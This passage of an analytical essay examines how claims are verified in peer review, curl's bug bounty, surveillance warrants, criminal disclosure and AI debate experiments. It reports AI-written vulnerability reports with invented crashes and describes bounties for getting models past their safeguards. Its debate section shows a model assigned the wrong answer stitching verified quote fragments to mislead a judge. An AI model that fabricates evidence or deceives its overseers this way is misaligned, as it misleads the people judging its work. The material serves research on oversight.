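Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator as programme chairs and found invented references in 8 of 408 submissions to a security conference and 11 of 298 to a social computing one. One fake was so plausible that the chair it named as author had to check their own publications to make sure it wasn't real. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, reports that its reviewers caught many fakes in 2026. Its final checks of accepted papers still found more than 100 with references to nonexistent work, and it rejected papers at that stage too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the researchers who did the *Lancet* audit want journals to check references automatically before peer review.

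People disagree about whether rejection is fair. Stringhini and Blackburn argue that if authors did not check their references, nobody can trust the rest of the paper, and that correcting the reference leaves in place whatever claim the AI attached to it. In response to GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. That could well explain many of the 27 mixed references in Ansari's sample, but it is less likely to explain the 66 that resemble no real work.

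*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests instead that conferences stop demanding long discussions of earlier work and let authors attach a saved AI-assisted literature search, with its queries and results. Authors would then have one less reason to pad their reference lists, but readers would still have to trust the authors' account of the papers they did cite.

Authors can also run the checkers themselves before they submit. Stringhini and Blackburn accept that this helps careless authors hide their carelessness, but they would rather have the fake references removed. Removing them still leaves citations to real sources that do not support the claim, an error that courts also find harder to catch. Stringhini and Blackburn consider this the more insidious problem, and Hallucinator does not check for it.

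### Errors planted in manuscripts

A reviewer has to look outside the manuscript to discover a fake reference. Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ* tested how well reviewers find errors in the manuscript itself. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they inserted nine major and five minor errors into three articles that had already passed review. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each article, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that the articles were reports of randomised trials and that the experimenters had removed the original authors' names.

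Other studies have found similar results. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, which Fiona Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, reviewers commented on an average of two of eight weaknesses planted in a paper. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

An editor usually hears from more than one reviewer, which helps. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, at least one would find it about 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

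General training seems to do little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, though results varied widely between trials. Training for a narrower task worked better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. Junior researchers who had learned to use an online tool for checking reports of randomised trials spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

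Defenders of peer review reply that it was never a way to detect fraud. Reviewers judge whether a study is interesting and sound, and they assume the authors did what they say they did. This is a fair answer when the fraud is in data the reviewers never received. It works less well for the *BMJ* experiments, because the planted errors were weaknesses in how a study was done or reported, and reviewers have to assess those to judge whether it is sound. Checking whether a reference exists needs no expertise, so it makes more sense to have software do it than to ask specialists to do it unpaid.

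### Asking authors for their data

Many scientific claims depend on measurements that only the authors have. A graph in a manuscript may summarise hundreds of numbers or images, and the reviewer usually gets only the graph, even if the underlying record exists.

Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, reports on the 180 manuscripts he handled as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and 2019. He asked for raw data before review for 41 of them, usually because the results looked "too beautiful to be true." In 21 cases the authors withdrew the manuscript without sending any. In the other 20 they sent something, but he rejected 19 because the data were inadequate. In nine cases the authors had supplied only part of the data or none of it, and in seven the data did not match the results in the manuscript. Two sets of images showed signs of duplication or improper cutting and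 pasting. One of the 41 manuscripts went on to review, and the journal published it.

Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals whose policies require or recommend that authors share raw data on request. Miyakawa requested the data for all 12. He got no answer for ten and a refusal for one. For the last, he received data for one sample per condition, although there should have been six.

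Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed. There are more innocent explanations, some of which he mentions. Authors may not have wanted to spend time gathering files when another journal would publish without them, and he had also asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections that some may have preferred not to provide. These were also the manuscripts that had made him suspicious, so the 97% failure rate is weak evidence about papers in general. He also suggests that more than a quarter of the 180 manuscripts may have involved fabrication, but he bases that estimate on two informal Twitter polls. The same article gives a firmer number from a visual check of 20,621 published papers, which found problematic figures in 3.8% of them and signs of deliberate manipulation in at least half of those.

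An editor can require the data, and reject a paper that comes without them, without knowing which explanation is right. Judge Castel similarly ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce copies of their cases. Such a requirement puts the work on the party who has the record. Someone could still invent a realistic data file, but other people would then have something to examine.

Researchers at Duke University published patterns of gene activity that supposedly predicted which cancer drugs would work for a patient, and the papers passed peer review. The biostatisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes looked into the method because doctors at their own hospital wanted to use it. Working from the data files, they found that some lists of genes were off by one row and that some labels were reversed, so that cells resistant to a drug counted as sensitive to it. Nobody could have seen these errors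 in the published graphs. Such errors can be innocent, but *The role of metadata in reproducible computational research* describes the Duke results as manipulated and falsified, and treats the case as one of two turning points in the debate over irreproducible research.

Few people have such a practical reason to reanalyse someone else's data. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern tries to create one by paying reviewers, much as software companies pay for bug reports. Since 2024 it has offered a fee for checking an influential published paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors found. The authors have to agree to the check, and the programme pays them too.

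Their agreement solves the problem of access for the papers that take part, because willing authors can hand over their data and code. But authors who have something to hide can decline, and if Miyakawa's 12 letters are any guide, many others will not reply. A journal can avoid this by requiring authors to share their data as a condition of publication. *Molecular Brain* decided to do this from March 2020, with exceptions for confidential or proprietary data.

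## Bug bounties, where running the program settles the claim

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw in software. The money gives outsiders a reason to check, which most peer reviewers lack, and the ERROR programme tries the same approach with published science. Developers who release software are implicitly claiming that it is reasonably safe to use. Whoever reports a flaw is the challenger, the developers are usually the judge, and the program is the record.

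curl is a free program that moves data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged in detail about its bug bounty, which ran from 2019 to 2026, and about what happened after the payments stopped.

### From report to payment

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled security reports. A reporter sent the suspected flaw privately through HackerOne, a company that hosts such reports. Members of curl's seven-person security team then assessed it, which took hours to days. They asked questions and ran any code the reporter had supplied. Most reports described no security problem, so the team soon closed them.

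If the flaw was real, the curl team and the reporter agreed on its severity and worked out a first patch. The fix usually went into the next regular release, at most eight weeks away. On release day the team published the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The reporter could claim a reward only after that. Rewards came from a separate fund and were larger for more severe flaws. The team also made every closed report public, including the rejected ones, so outsiders could check its decisions.

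The pointer in this system is a *reproducer*, a script or small program that triggers the flaw. A maintainer runs it and sees whether the crash or leak happens. The result doesn't depend on who reported the flaw or how confident they sound, and because curl's code is public, anyone else can run the same test. Running the program shows its behaviour directly, whereas a set of accounts can misdescribe what happened in a shop, as Horizon's did.

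A written account of a test is much weaker evidence than running the test. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows an AI-written report that included an account of a crash and a session in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the crash and debugger session were invented, as anyone who tried to reproduce them would have discovered.

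But running the program doesn't settle whether a flaw matters. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that the curl team can label a report "NONE", meaning it poses no real security risk and is at most an ordinary bug. In May 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team agreed with one. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

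Another reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot. The curl team agreed that this was a bug and fixed it, but refused to give it a CVE number because an attack would have needed several unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, which sided with curl after more than four months. Both sides agreed on what the program did and disagreed only about whether the bug deserved a CVE number. An appeal is valuable here because the people judging a report also wrote the code, and may be reluctant to admit that it is unsafe.

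### Why curl stopped paying

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the bounty paid more than $100,000 over its life for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For years more than 15% of reports were valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

AI-written nonsense was part of the reason. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July 2025 that it made up about 20% of submissions, while about 5% were valid. Removing it all would have raised the valid share only to about 6%. Most of the remaining reports were poor, and the team often suspected that AI had written them but couldn't clearly tell.

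The team banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent in nonsense reports generated with AI, and HackerOne lowered their reputation scores, but they could open new accounts. Stenberg also complained of reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but did nothing to help fix it. The payments ended on 31 January 2026. He suspected the money had attracted much of the abuse, but money can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports.

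Reports kept coming after curl stopped paying for them, and they got much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were valid. Almost all the reporters were using AI. It is hard to say how much ending payments contributed to the improvement, since curl also changed its reporting platform twice that winter and AI models were improving quickly. But the doubling suggests that challengers need little or no payment once AI has made it easy to look for bugs. They could still earn public credit for finding one, and AI companies could use such finds to advertise their models.

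### The cost of a false challenge

The formula for the catch rate leaves out the time a judge spends on challenges that fail. Suppose checking a report takes maintainers 3 hours, and a valid one saves them or their users 60 hours later. If *s* is the share of valid reports, the average report saves a net 60*s* − 3 hours. This is zero when *s* is 3/60, or 5%, so the scheme loses time if the share of valid reports is any lower. At 15%, the average net saving is 6 hours per report, while at 2% the scheme loses 1.8 hours per report.

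The 60 hours is only an illustration, but curl's experience gives some idea of how long checking takes. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With 60 hours saved, the break-even share would be between 2.5% and 20%.

The break-even share also rises if the flaws are trivial. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source software for flaws, sent curl a batch of 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability described in the report. At 3 hours each, checking all 45 would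 take 135 hours. If the five vulnerabilities were worth 60 hours each, the batch would produce a net gain of 165 hours. If they were worth 20 hours each, it would produce a net loss of 35 hours, unless the 36 bugs were worth fixing for their own sake. Some probably were, but Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into.

Even reports that are worth reading on average can overwhelm a small team. curl received about ten a day during one week in October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. At 3 hours each, that is 30 hours of work a day for a team whose members mostly work on curl part-time. The team had already refused all reports in July so that its members could rest.

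Sending reports can cost far less than checking them. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Under curl's bounty, someone who could produce a report for a dollar would have profited on average if it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning the typical $1,150. In the 3-hour example, a report needs a one-in-twenty chance to be worth the maintainers' time, so people could expect to profit from sending reports with odds between those two figures even though they weren't worth reviewing.

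### Deposits, demonstrations and reputations

A refundable deposit could close that gap. If reporters lost $60 for each invalid report and the average reward was $1,150, they would break even at a 5% chance of being right, which is also the maintainers' break-even point. This assumes reporters can estimate their chances, but Stenberg thinks many people who sent bad reports sincerely believed they were helping.

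Stenberg rejected a fee because handling international payments and refunds is a burden, and because it would deter some people with real findings. A fee would be hardest on reporters who are poor, or who have found a real bug but can't predict whether the team will call it a vulnerability. It would also give the team a financial reason to reject reports. Since curl no longer pays rewards, an honest reporter would risk $60 and could gain only credit.

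Requiring a working reproducer seems better, because the reporter then has to show what the program does. This used to exclude people who could spot a mistake by reading the code but couldn't build a demonstration. That is less of a problem now. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that building one was once really complicated but now takes "just a prompt or two." Some flaws would still be hard to demonstrate, such as those that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware.

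A reproducer also does little to show whether a bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers, but the team still had to decide how much each report mattered. Some AI-found flaws appear only when a program uses curl's options in a combination that nobody is likely to try.

Accepting reports only from people with a good record would take little effort and make new accounts useless, but it would also shut out most of curl's reporters, including any skilled newcomer who had found a serious flaw. Stenberg says that most reports come from people who have never sent curl one before.

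Since late October, curl has asked reporters to post low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This excludes nobody, but attackers can read the reports too, and users are exposed for a little longer.

### Flaws that stay open

Once the team has confirmed a flaw, someone still has to fix it. Two weeks after Anthropic's 45 reports reached curl, 11 of the bugs in them were still waiting. The backlog is much larger across open-source software as a whole. Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's code. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, using the ledger of 2 November:

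| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about, but the true figure is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's summary lists 629 flaws with a released patch, including the 217. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of its criticism.

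Maintainers had also had less than two months to deal with a large part of the reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries since 8 September, while the number marked fixed had risen by only 15. Whatever the reason, most of the known flaws were still open, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

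Not all of these flaws are confirmed, either. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. It gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2% for those that outside security firms did check, but curl accepted only 11% of Anthropic's 45 reports. Most of the difference is probably due to definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if the maintainers won't treat it as a security problem. By that standard, curl confirmed 41 of the 45, or 91%.

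### When nobody finds a flaw

A working reproducer proves that a flaw exists, but failed attempts can't prove that none remains, because even a small program has more possible inputs than anyone could try. If 300 randomly chosen inputs cause no failure, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such inputs would. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary use but not for attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

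The Mythos scan of May 2026 covered about 178,000 lines of curl's code and found one vulnerability, which did not involve misuse of memory. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June that curl had 18 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a memory error that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

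A bounty that nobody claims is even harder to interpret, because people who look and find nothing rarely announce it. Perhaps a hundred experts tried and failed, or perhaps nobody tried. To tell the difference, the developer would have to record the unsuccessful searches too.

### Rewards for getting past an AI model's safeguards

AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also offered rewards to people who can get a model to give dangerous help that its safeguards should block. The obvious record is again the system itself, which the developer can run with the same input. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may work only some of the time. If it works one time in ten, a developer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work. With 30 tries, the chance falls to about 4%. The rules therefore have to specify how many tries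 count, and on which version of the model. The version matters because a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, and outsiders can't keep an old copy as they can with curl.

The developer can check what the model wrote on a particular occasion in its logs, which are harder to fake than a screenshot. The logs alone can't establish whether the answer was dangerous, because that depends on whether it was accurate and detailed enough to help someone do harm. Nobody should test this by following the instructions, so the developer needs a list of forbidden requests, a marking scheme, and an expert or another AI model to apply them.

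Deciding whether an answer is dangerous is much like deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. But curl's team can at least compare a reported flaw with curl's documentation and published internet standards. The team also publishes its reasoning, and a reporter who disagrees can appeal to MITRE. An AI developer, by contrast, has good reason to keep a successful attack secret until it has fixed the weakness. If the developer also controls the logs and the marking scheme, a reporter whose claim it rejects may be unable to show anyone else that the decision was wrong.

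## Secret surveillance warrants and withheld police files

Government investigators, like AI developers that control their own logs, often hold the file that might contradict them. When the US government asks a secret court for permission to wiretap someone, the target doesn't know about the request, so no one challenges it. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer has a strong motive to challenge the prosecution's case but may never see the crucial page of the police file.

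### A court that hears only the government

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, who rule on requests to wiretap or search people for intelligence purposes. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Before allowing a wiretap, the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or is acting for one. An order against a US citizen or permanent resident lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it.

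Police also get ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but a defendant can challenge the warrant later if the case goes to trial. Defendants rarely get that chance with FISA surveillance. The government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it intended to use FISA information, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Courts have almost never let defence lawyers read FISA applications.

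The judges modify or deny many applications. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. But a judge works from what the government submits, and even a careful one is unlikely to notice that the FBI has left something out.

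### The Woods file

In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded the next year with the Woods procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes them as an internal process that makes up for the lack of an adversarial one.

The case agent has to assemble a *Woods file*, which contains a supporting document for each factual statement in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent who handles the informant or another authorised official has to approve the statements about the informant's reliability. The case agent and a supervisor then sign a form stating that they have checked each statement against the file. For a renewal, the agent has to verify the old statements again.

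Even a perfect Woods file can leave an informant's claims unverified. If an informant says two people met in Moscow, the file needs to show only that the informant said so, not that they met. The file also can't reveal what the agents left out of the warrant application, because it supports only the statements they included.

### The Carter Page applications

From October 2016 to September 2017, the FBI had permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with Russia. It made four applications, and a different judge approved each. Senior officials had scrutinized the first more closely than usual, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions across the four. Seven were in the first application and were repeated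 in the renewals, which added ten more.

Most of the 17 errors were omissions. Another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI used those dealings as evidence against him without telling the court that he had reported them.

Page could have told the court himself that he had helped US agencies. He told news outlets so in the spring of 2017, and the FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the last warrant application asked for a definite answer on whether he had been a source. An FBI lawyer received an email from the other agency that referred to records of its relationship with Page. The lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the email and sent it to the supervisor, who then signed the application. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

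Agents could have caught some of the other errors if they had followed the Woods procedures. The applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a private investigator, and stated that his earlier work had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings." The team had never cleared this description with Steele's handling agent, who told the inspectors that he would not have approved it.

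The inspectors examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses to find all this. They found no evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, but they didn't get satisfactory explanations either. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020), the court learned of the misstatements largely thanks to the inspectors. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications lacked probable cause.

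### Twenty-nine other applications

To find out whether the Page case was an anomaly, the inspectors chose 29 of the 3,399 applications the FBI had made over five years to surveil or search Americans. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, an average of about 20 each.

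The FBI then reviewed the same 29 applications and searched its offices for other missing files. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final counts:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors that the Justice Department reported to the court | 209, in 27 of the 29 applications |
| Errors that the department considered material | 4 of the 209 |
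| Other statements without adequate support in the Woods file, for which the FBI later found support elsewhere | 209 |
| Missing or incomplete Woods files, among more than 7,000 applications | At least 183 |

The inspectors did not choose the 29 at random, so these rates may not hold for all applications. They also compared each application only with its Woods file and did not look for omitted facts, which were the main problem in the Page case. The audit is good evidence that agents and supervisors often signed for checks they had not done properly, but much weaker evidence of how often an application misled the court as badly as Page's did.

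### Were the errors material?

The government replied that very few of the errors mattered. An error is material if it could influence the judge's finding of probable cause. The Justice Department judged four of the 209 errors to be material and concluded that none of the 209 had undermined such a finding. The FBI pointed out that the first 14 applications it reviewed contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64, only one as material.

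The error rate was 2.4% per statement. These applications averaged nearly 190 statements each, so if errors occurred at random at that rate, only about one application in a hundred would have none.

The FBI's public statement gave misspellings and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors. By the final count, 80 of the 205 non-material errors were typing or date errors. Another 93 were other discrepancies with the source document, 17 were statements with no support, and 15 attributed information to the wrong source. One application stated that the target had returned from a particular country of counterintelligence concern, but according to the file the trip was to a different continent.

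The Justice Department decided that naming the wrong continent for a trip was not a material error. It may have been right, because the rest of the evidence could have been strong enough without the trip. But the department was judging its own applications, and nobody represented the target. The inspectors took no position on which errors were material, but they noted that 34 earlier internal reviews had identified about 390 problems and classed none as material.

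### Lawyers who work for the court

Some of the reforms that followed make the government check itself more carefully. Since July 2021, the case agent has normally sworn to the application, instead of a headquarters manager who knew the case less well. Justice Department lawyers now search a sample of applications for omissions and planned to stop telling the FBI in advance which applications they would review. A 2024 law requires applications to include potentially exculpatory information known to the applicant. It also generally sends renewals for surveillance of Americans back to the same judge, who can compare them with the earlier application.

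Since 2015 the court has also been able to appoint *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers or technical experts who advise it. It normally has to appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court received 352 applications in 2024, and it and its appeal court made seven appointments. An application can contain many false statements without raising a new question of law, so this system was never likely to catch the errors in Page's case.

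An amicus can't freely examine the FBI's file. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) gave the amicus specified materials. It quoted the law, which allows only eligible people to access classified information, and only to the extent consistent with national security.

The 2024 law added lawyers whose job is closer to a challenger's. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1803*, the presiding judge must name one or more attorneys to review each application that targets an American. They give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any problems, and recommend what to do. Searching the FBI's files isn't part of their job, but they can recommend that the judge ask for more information.

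Asking the right question may not be enough if the lawyer cannot check the answer. In September 2016 a Justice Department lawyer drafting the first Page application asked the case agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope." The FBI had received information the month before that contradicted this, but the lawyer had no file to compare the answer with.

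Letting the court's lawyers search the complete case file would probably achieve more than another signed certificate of accuracy. They could check a random sample. The government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025, so one in ten would be about 25 files a year, slightly fewer than the inspectors took on in their audit.

### Favourable evidence that the defence never sees

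A defendant in a criminal trial has a lawyer who wants to find mistakes in the prosecution's case. The defendant's right to see favourable evidence comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1963. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors had withheld from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion confessed to the killing.

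In Brady v. Maryland, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution when they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that discredits a prosecution witness and to evidence that only the police know about. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Before a trial, prosecutors estimate this themselves, and they already believe the defendant is guilty.

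A failure to disclose evidence is hard to detect because the defence doesn't know what the police file should contain. Unlike published case law, the file has no public index. If a witness statement is missing, the remaining documents may look complete. Most American convictions also come from guilty pleas, so there is often no trial at which a witness might accidentally reveal what was withheld.

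In 1985 prosecutors in New Orleans convicted John Thompson of an attempted armed robbery and then of a murder. They had a laboratory report showing that the robber had type B blood. Thompson had type O. In 1994 one of the prosecutors, who was dying, told a colleague that he had hidden the blood evidence, and the colleague kept quiet. An investigator working for Thompson found the report in the crime laboratory's files in 1999, about a month before Thompson's scheduled execution. A new jury acquitted Thompson of the murder in 2003.

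In *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020), the National Registry of Exonerations, a university research project, examined 2,400 exonerations up to February 2019 and found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them. This figure can't be applied to all criminal cases, because discovering hidden evidence is one way to win an exoneration. It also probably misses some concealment in the exonerations themselves that remains undiscovered.

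### Opening the whole file

Thompson's lawyers wanted to prove him innocent but did not have the laboratory report, and another lawyer would not have helped without it. The surveillance court has the opposite problem, since giving access to the Woods files would achieve nothing unless someone had a reason to read them.

Some states have adopted open-file rules, which require prosecutors to hand over most of the investigation file whether or not they think it helps the defence. North Carolina passed a broad rule in 2004. Texas followed with a law that took effect in 2014, after the exoneration of Michael Morton, who had spent nearly 25 years in prison for his wife's murder. Prosecutors had not given his trial lawyers a transcript in which his mother-in-law said the couple's three-year-old son had described the killing to her and told her his father was not at home.

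Access to the underlying data greatly helped the defense when three Duke University lacrosse players faced rape charges in North Carolina in 2006. Their lawyers worked through nearly 2,000 pages of laboratory data and discovered that the laboratory had found DNA from other men and left it out of its report. The state later dropped all charges and declared the players innocent.

Few defendants can pay for that much reading. A long-standing American guideline limits a public defender to 150 felony cases a year. A lawyer working 40 hours a week would have about 14 hours for each case, and watching police body-camera footage could take up most of that time. Police may also write less down if they know the defence will read their notes.

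Studies of these rules have had mixed results. Jenia Turner and Allison Redlich's *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2016) surveyed lawyers in North Carolina and in Virginia, which then had much narrower disclosure rules, and found that North Carolina prosecutors disclosed more evidence before guilty pleas. But Ben Grunwald's *The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (2017), a study of case outcomes in North Carolina and Texas, found little evidence that open files had improved results for defendants on average. An average could easily hide a large benefit to the few people whose files contain something like Thompson's blood test.

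### Evidence that arrives after the trial

An open file would not have cleared everyone, because when a witness sincerely picks out the wrong person, the police notes and the testimony will match. DNA testing, which reached American courts in the late 1980s, could expose such mistakes because it created a new record from old material such as stained clothing. The result doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and another laboratory can often repeat the test. In Morton's case, DNA on a bandana found near his house led to the real killer.

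In *Judging Innocence* (2008), Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 people exonerated by DNA tests in the United States. Before the tests, appeal courts had overturned 14% of these convictions that they reviewed in written decisions. The rate was about the same for comparable rape and murder convictions in which no DNA test had cleared the defendant. The judges' review of the trial record did not single out the innocent, partly because appeal judges mainly look for legal errors and defer to juries on the facts.

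By 2020 the Innocence Project, which represents prisoners seeking DNA tests, had counted 375 DNA exonerations, 69% of them involving mistaken eyewitnesses. Most were rape cases, often with murder, because those crimes tend to leave biological material. A robbery at gunpoint may leave none. Witnesses to robberies are probably no better at recognising strangers, but a DNA test can seldom show which of them were wrong.

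## AI debate about a text the judge cannot see

Early experiments on AI debate avoided the problem of missing evidence by using questions that could be answered from a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't.

### How a debate and a consultancy work

The stories come mostly from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers favour its old science fiction, which judges are unlikely to know. A typical story is about 5,000 words long. Most people who had 45 seconds with a story got the questions wrong, while everyone who read it at their own pace got them right. Each question has four possible answers, and the researchers keep the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

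In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a debate goes like this:

1. Two copies of a language model receive the story, the question and both answers. The researchers tell each copy which answer to defend.
2. Both copies write an opening argument of up to 150 words, without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's opening and criticises it.
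4. Each replies to the criticism.
5. The judge, who sees only the question, the two answers and the transcript, picks an answer.

In *consultancy*, the procedure compared with debate, a single model argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge questions it between rounds. Its arguments can be twice as long as a debater's, so the judge gets about as much text as in a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward one that only sounds true.

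Researchers call this arrangement *information asymmetry* because the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the source is a story, and the debaters show the judge parts of it by quoting it. Software compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as a *verified quote* if the words match exactly. The judge is instructed not to trust any other quotations.

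This check would have caught the invented quotations in *Noland*, but it shows only that the quoted words are in the story. In one debate that Michael and colleagues published, the debater arguing for the wrong answer joined several certified fragments into a sentence, skipped five words or punctuation marks between two of them, and added the word "would." The judge could trust each fragment but could not see the text between them. The judge stopped after one round and chose the wrong answer.

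The check is also useless if the judge ignores it. In Khan and colleagues' study, the model judges at first believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers rewrote the judges' instructions, then tested the new instructions by changing how quotations were marked in finished debates. The judge's accuracy fell when they marked the honest side's quotations as unverified and rose when they did the same to the dishonest side's.

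### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first debates on QuALITY questions in 2022, with human debaters and judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons. The debaters faced at most one rebuttal, so they risked less by making a false claim. The judges could not ask questions, and they may have learned more from the 90 seconds they had to skim the story than from the debaters.

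Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story completely from the judge and let each debate run as long as the judge wanted. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation. The judge then gave a probability for each answer, asked questions, and decided whether to continue.

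The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect about −0.47. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worth having if it will raise that judge's confidence to 92%, where the expected score is about −0.40 before the extra deduction.

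Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies averaged 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better on average by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

The ten-point difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also started the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of people. The difference remained significant after correcting for which judges took part, but barely (p = 0.049).

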